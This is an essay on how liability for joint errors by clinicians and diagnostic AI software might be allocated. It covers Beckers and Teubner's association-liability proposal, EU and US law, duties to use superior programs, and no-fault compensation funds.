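Product liability covers defects in design or manufacture and failures to warn. In many US states, a patient would have to show that a workable alternative design existed. Courts have also hesitated to apply rules for physical goods to software, and their rulings have been inconsistent. One court dismissed a claim against the maker of a surgical robot because the patient could not show how the robot's failure had caused his injuries. Another upheld an award against a developer whose software caused a catheter to keep destroying heart tissue.

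When a radiologist dismisses a correct flag after nine false ones, the patient's claims against the radiologist, the hospital and the developer could all fail, leaving the patient without compensation. The radiologist might show that competent colleagues would have looked just as briefly by that point in the night. The hospital might show that it bought an authorized program, trained its staff and used the recommended threshold. The developer could point out that its program flagged the scan.

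Patients may also struggle to prove causation. Of the seven misses in the invented example of 100 bleeds, five had no flag, and the radiologist would have found two of those five reading alone. Suppose all five patients sue the developer, claiming that the missing flag misled her. Civil courts generally require a claim to be more likely than not to be true. If there is no record of her unaided judgment, each patient has only a 40% chance of being one of the two she would have found, so all five could lose.

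### Attributing the error to the association

Beckers and Teubner (2023), in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, propose a remedy for errors like these. Their example is loosely based on the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore finance. Journalists use software to sort the documents, then accuse an innocent person. Beckers and Teubner think current law would leave that person without compensation, because the software worked as intended and the journalists checked its results diligently.

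Under their solution, a court would first attribute the wrongful act to the human-machine association as a whole. The claimant would have to prove that the association's decision caused the damage, but not which member made the error. Since the association has no money, the court would then pass the liability to the people and companies behind it, such as the producer, the programmers, the sellers and the humans who worked with the software. Each would owe a share based on how much they benefited from the association and how much control they had over it.

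If one company coordinates this network through contracts, the claimant would recover the money from that company first. The company could then reclaim the other members' shares from them. Beckers and Teubner expect that this company will usually be the producer.

This is the fullest legal version of the idea that clinician and software act as a hybrid. It avoids the main problem with holding the pair itself liable, which is that the pair has no assets. The people and companies who pay have assets of their own.

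Beckers and Teubner would use the rule only when a simpler one doesn't apply. When someone delegates a task to a program that makes its own decisions, Beckers and Teubner would hold the user liable for the program's wrongful decisions, much as an employer is liable for an employee's. The user can be an organization, so this kind of liability might suit the Danish hospital that let software diagnose knee X-rays. For harm from many interacting algorithms with no human involved, as in a sudden stock market crash, they propose an industry-financed fund.

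### Dividing a million dollars

Suppose a radiologist and a triage program both miss a patient's bleed, and a court awards the patient $1 million. Beckers and Teubner give no formula for combining benefit and control, so this example averages the two, using invented percentages.

| Member | Share of benefit | Share of control | Network share | Owes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | 40% | 50% | 45% | $450,000 |
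| Hospital | 55% | 35% | 45% | $450,000 |
| Radiologist | 5% | 15% | 10% | $100,000 |

If the developer coordinates the network, it pays the patient $1 million and then reclaims $450,000 from the hospital and $100,000 from the radiologist. The patient doesn't have to wait while the three argue about who did what. If nobody coordinates the network, each member owes only its own share, so a bankrupt developer would leave the patient $450,000 short.

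Setting the shares would be difficult. The developer's income from the hospital is easy to find, but the hospital's benefit is harder to value because it might include faster reports and a radiologist it didn't have to hire. Control is even harder to measure because the developer built the model, the hospital may have chosen the threshold, and the radiologist can overrule any flag. The hospital would owe $550,000 if the court considered only benefit and $350,000 if it considered only control.

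Beckers and Teubner compare their scheme to market-share liability, in which manufacturers pay in proportion to their sales. Sales figures are much easier to agree on than control over a radiology department. A dispute about control would also reopen the question of who contributed what, which the first step was meant to make unnecessary, though the patient might already have been compensated by then.

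It may also be unclear who coordinates the network. The developer sells the same program to many hospitals, but each hospital hires its own radiologists and connects the program to its own worklist. In the journalism example, Beckers and Teubner accept that the central member could be the news organization or the producer.

A salaried radiologist could have to pay under this proposal, because the association's human members also owe a share. Her salary probably doesn't rise when the program speeds up her work, which is a reason to make her share very small. The hospital could also pay her share, as employers often do for negligent employees, bringing its total to 55%. Otherwise, a careful radiologist would be worse off than under negligence law, because she would owe $100,000 for an error that wasn't her fault.

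Spreading the cost could also make some members less careful. The American judge Learned Hand expressed the duty to take precautions as *B* < *PL*, where *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. If the precaution would prevent the harm entirely, a member who pays only a share *s* of the loss has a financial reason to take it only when:

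*B* < *s* × *PL*

Suppose a hospital could prevent one $1 million award a year by having radiologists read every scan once before seeing the software's flag, at a cost of $600,000. If the hospital paid the whole award, the precaution would save it $400,000 a year. If it paid only 45% of the award, it would spend $600,000 to save $450,000. The parties sharing liability would still gain as a group, so they could agree to split the cost, but the hospital would have no financial reason to pay for the precaution alone.

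The developer's incentive would be much stronger, because improving the program can prevent errors at every hospital that uses it. If a $600,000 improvement prevented one such award at each of 10 hospitals, the developer's 45% share would save it $4.5 million. Medical Economics (2025) reports that physicians and health systems in the United States carry most of the liability, while manufacturers are comparatively sheltered. Moving some of the cost to developers could therefore make care safer overall, even if it made hospitals somewhat less careful.

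### When the shared rule would apply

Two of the conditions that Beckers and Teubner set are hard to apply in a hospital. First, the association's decision must have been unlawful. A false accusation can be unlawful however careful the journalists were, but missing a bleed is normally unlawful only if somebody was negligent. A court would need a standard of care for the radiologist and the program together, which Beckers and Teubner don't provide for medicine. It could use a standard such as what a competent radiologist working with a well-adjusted program would have found.

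The other condition is that the work of human and machine must be so intertwined that nobody can attribute the decision to either. A triage program rarely meets this condition, because the log records the flag and the report records the radiologist's conclusion. For the tenth flag, a court could find that the program was right and the radiologist dismissed it, and apply ordinary negligence law instead. The shared rule better fits a long exchange with a language-model assistant, especially if the doctor settles on a treatment that neither had proposed at the start.

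This condition could also reward bad record-keeping. A hospital with complete logs might have to pay in full for its radiologist's error, while one that kept no logs could share the cost with the developer. Courts would have to penalize missing records to prevent this.

### European law in December 2026

The European Union is making it easier to claim against developers without treating clinician and software as an association. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) classes software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for injuries from a defect, even if the manufacturer was not at fault. Member states must apply these rules to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026.

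Some countries will pass their national laws late. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that five days before the deadline, the Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament. Patients generally cannot sue a private company directly under an EU directive, so an Austrian patient may have to wait for the national law.

Manufacturers have traditionally been able to defend themselves by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. Under the directive, they lose this defense if the defect comes from an update under their control, or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety. But they are not responsible if a hospital doesn't install a safety update that they supplied. If an update or its own learning substantially changes a program, it counts as a new product, so software sold before the deadline can come under the new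 rules later.

The update to the readmission program made it more accurate overall but shifted its errors to elderly patients. The manufacturer could not escape liability by showing that the original version was safe. But an injured patient would still have to show that the updated version was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a court might not see a defect in a program that had become more accurate. The patient might do better to argue that the manufacturer should have warned doctors about the new errors among elderly patients.

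The directive also makes defects and causal links easier to prove. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the manufacturer does not comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the patient shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption. It is uncertain whether these rules would help the patients who each had a 40% chance of having been harmed by a missing flag.

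If a defect contributed to the injury, the manufacturer must pay the patient in full even if a radiologist also made a mistake. It may then seek a contribution from others under national law. For the patient, this is close to what Beckers and Teubner propose for a coordinating company, except that the manufacturer is liable only if its product was defective. A program that flagged her scan correctly may not be defective.

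The EU's AI Act regulates safety and does not itself compensate patients. It requires hospitals to assign qualified staff to oversee high-risk systems, and developers to design those systems so that the staff can override the output and stay aware of automation bias. An amendment, which the law firm Steptoe dates to 27 July 2026, delayed these duties. For AI in medical devices, they now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, according to another law firm, Taylor Wessing. Until then, a patient harmed by poor oversight will have to rely mainly on national negligence law.

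The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to prove fault, but withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, and that a leading center-right member replied that the AI Act was enough.

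Patients harmed by joint errors of clinicians and software probably lost less from the proposal's withdrawal than this dispute suggests. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, points out that the proposal treated cases where a clinician acts on AI advice as posing no special difficulty for liability law. She thinks this was wrong, because clinicians cannot easily question a program whose biases and reasoning are hidden from them.

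These reforms do not apply in England and Wales. A court there has held that software is not a "product" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, although the intellectual property law firm Marks & Clerk considers the question unsettled. The Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law, plans to review the question.

### American cases and state rules

The research institute Stanford HAI (2024) found only 51 US cases involving physical injury from AI or other software. Most concerned defects in software for managing care, physicians' use of software in decisions, or malfunctions in devices that contain software.

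In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the court accepted as viable a claim that a defective screen design in drug-management software had misled physicians, according to the American Council on Science and Health. That ruling let the claim go ahead but didn't establish that the developer was liable. The boy who took 38½ pills at UCSF might have had a similar argument, because the order screen multiplied the intended dose by his weight.

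In Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), Stanford law professor Michelle Mello suggests that under the present system, a poor program that nobody can explain may attract fewer lawsuits than a better one that is easy to understand, because lawyers will find it harder to prove that the poor one caused an injury. She adds that programs with a human in the loop may create more liability for hospitals and clinicians, since an error may be connected to how that person used the program.

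Mello also advises hospitals to negotiate contracts that make developers bear a fair share of liability, and to watch for disclaimers that shift it to users. So contracts may already determine the shares of liability that Beckers and Teubner would base on benefit and control. A large hospital group may get good terms, but a small practice has much less bargaining power, and the radiologist may have no part in the negotiation.

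States differ on whether a professional must make the decision. A California law that took effect in 2025, sometimes called the Physicians Make Decisions Act, requires a licensed professional to decide whether treatment is medically necessary when an insurer reviews a claim. The law followed concern about insurers' use of AI. *Your Doctor's AI Is Listening* (2026) describes class actions accusing Cigna, UnitedHealth and Humana of rejecting claims without adequate human review. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which a program from the company Doctronic renews some routine prescriptions without a doctor approving each one.

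### When the software is better than the doctor

If a program is more accurate than most doctors, a doctor who ignores it may look negligent. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, argue that once machine-learning diagnosis proves superior, existing malpractice law will require doctors to use it. They warn that this could make medicine rely too heavily on machines.

Berz does not think that English law creates a duty to use a program just because it gets better results on average. Under a test from the 1957 case *Bolam*, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did. A 1997 case, *Bolitho*, added that this opinion must stand up to logical scrutiny. Berz argues that a program that beats the average doctor may not beat the doctor in question, and that it may do worse for patients who were rare in its training data.

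In her view, a duty to use a program arises only if regulators have approved it, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has recommended it, and doctors have enough information about its data, purpose and limits. A doctor who then chose not to use it would need a better reason than unease, such as a patient unlike those the program was built for. Doctors could be legally expected to follow a particular output only if they could also understand, in clinical terms, why the program gave it.

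A clinician can also be negligent by following a program. Berz imagines a clinician who stops investigating when a program for detecting brain tumors misses a tumor. Relying on the program would ordinarily be reasonable if an official body had recommended it, but not if the clinician had ignored warnings about its limits or clear signs of disease.

Berz's point about the individual doctor is hard to reconcile with her own account of negligence, which measures everyone against a common standard. If competent radiologists generally do better with a program, a court may not be persuaded by one who thinks she doesn't need it.

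Her condition that doctors must understand the output is also debatable. A doctor could be negligent for withholding a drug that saves lives even if nobody knows how the drug works. Berz replies that drug approval gives doctors assurances that the approval of AI devices does not yet provide. That is a good reason to be cautious about most current programs, but a weak reason to ignore one that has reduced deaths in randomized trials.

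Deriving a duty from a program's accuracy is also difficult because an accurate program may not help the physicians who use it. In the GPT-4 trial, physicians who could use the model did barely better than those who couldn't, although the model alone far outscored both groups. A duty to use such a program might therefore achieve little, while a duty to follow it could achieve more but would leave the physician with much less to decide. Berz does not cover generative AI, so her framework doesn't settle what a doctor owes a patient when a language-model assistant's answer differs from the doctor's own.

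### Liability that follows the software's role

A proposal in *Nature* in July 2026 would vary liability according to the AI's role. Some version of this is reasonable, because a radiologist has much more control when a program only sorts her worklist than when it issues a diagnosis, and in Utah a particular prescription renewal may involve no doctor.

Much would depend on who defines the program's role. The official role can understate a program's influence, as it does with triage software, and that influence can grow while the official role stays the same. If radiologists check every output at first but accept nearly all of them after two years, the program is still officially advisory, but in practice its output often determines the decision.

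A fairer scheme would take into account how a department uses the program in practice, including how long radiologists spend on each scan and how often they override it. But the developer's liability would then depend on the habits of hospitals it doesn't control. The hospital and the developer could deal with this by reviewing the program's role every year and adjusting their contract. This would also give them a reason to notice when radiologists' checks had become a formality.

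### What a patient can prove

In October 2025, the medical journal *JAMA* published a report from a summit of clinicians, technology companies, regulators, insurers, lawyers and others. In Medical Brief's *Potential of medical liability pitfalls with increasing AI use*, Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor who co-wrote the report, says patients who sue may be unable to find out how a program works, propose a reasonable alternative design or prove that the program caused the harm. He adds that the defendants may blame one another and that their contracts may already have shifted liability to another party.

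The EU's directive should help with the first and third of these obstacles, but it doesn't stop a hospital and a developer from blaming each other. Mello, also an author of the report, thinks courts are well equipped to resolve such issues. But she expects this to take time, with inconsistent early decisions and uncertainty that raises costs for everyone.

Derek Angus, the report's first author, adds that the most widely adopted tools have been the least evaluated, and vice versa. The lack of evaluation is bad for patients' care and for their legal claims. To show that a hospital was careless to buy a program, a patient needs evidence of how often it fails, and that evidence may not exist.

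An error does not by itself prove that anyone was careless. Courts can sometimes infer negligence from an accident that would not normally happen if people took proper care. Berz thinks this will rarely work for AI, because even a well-tested program misses some cases, and control is spread among developers, hospitals and clinicians.

She sees more promise in how courts treat missing records. In *Keefe v. The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*, an employer had failed to measure noise levels as the law required, so the court viewed the worker's evidence more favorably and the employer's more skeptically. In *Shawe-Lincoln v. Neelakandan*, the defendant had no duty to keep a call log, and the court did not hold its absence against the defendant. By the same reasoning, a hospital that had a duty to keep a program's outputs but deleted them should be at a disadvantage in court.

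The AI Act will create such a duty, but hospitals will have to keep logs for only six months unless other rules require longer. The family who complained a year after a missed bleed might find that the hospital had lawfully deleted the logs.

### Compensation without fault

When the cause of an error is so hard to prove, a fund could pay the patient without asking who was at fault. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* suggests considering this for software that is opaque and keeps learning. Developers, physicians and other stakeholders might pay into the fund, for instance through a fee for each patient whose care involves the software. Florida and Virginia already have such funds for babies with certain birth injuries, and a federal program covers vaccine injuries. Berz would consider no-fault schemes in limited areas where hidden evidence makes it unfeasible to work out who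 was responsible.

A fund still needs a rule about whom to pay. Without the program, the radiologist in the invented example would have found only three of the seven missed bleeds. If the fund covered only harm that the program contributed to, it would have to identify those three cases, which is the task it was meant to avoid. If it covered all seven, a patient at a hospital without the program would still have to prove negligence after the same kind of miss. Disputes over which cases belong in Florida's fund have led to duplicate lawsuits.

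The fund could cover every avoidable medical injury, whether or not software was involved. That would be fairer, but it would cost much more and require a political decision about medicine as a whole.

A flat fee would also give a developer little reason to improve its program. The fund could charge more for programs that lead to more claims, as insurers often do, but it would then have to record which program, version and hospital each claim involved.

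The greater loss may be that a family could receive a check without learning why the radiologist dismissed the flag or why the hospital had left the threshold so low. Lawsuits don't reliably provide an explanation either, because many end in settlements, some of them confidential. But they at least give a family a way to question the people involved.

A no-fault scheme could include an inquiry. To be covered, hospitals and developers would have to keep their logs and answer the family's questions. People might be more candid if their answers did not determine who paid. The inquiry would also need the power to act on its findings. Beckers and Teubner would let the regulator in charge of their industry fund order companies to change or shut down dangerous systems. A fund for clinical software could have a similar power to make a hospital change its threshold or stop using a program.
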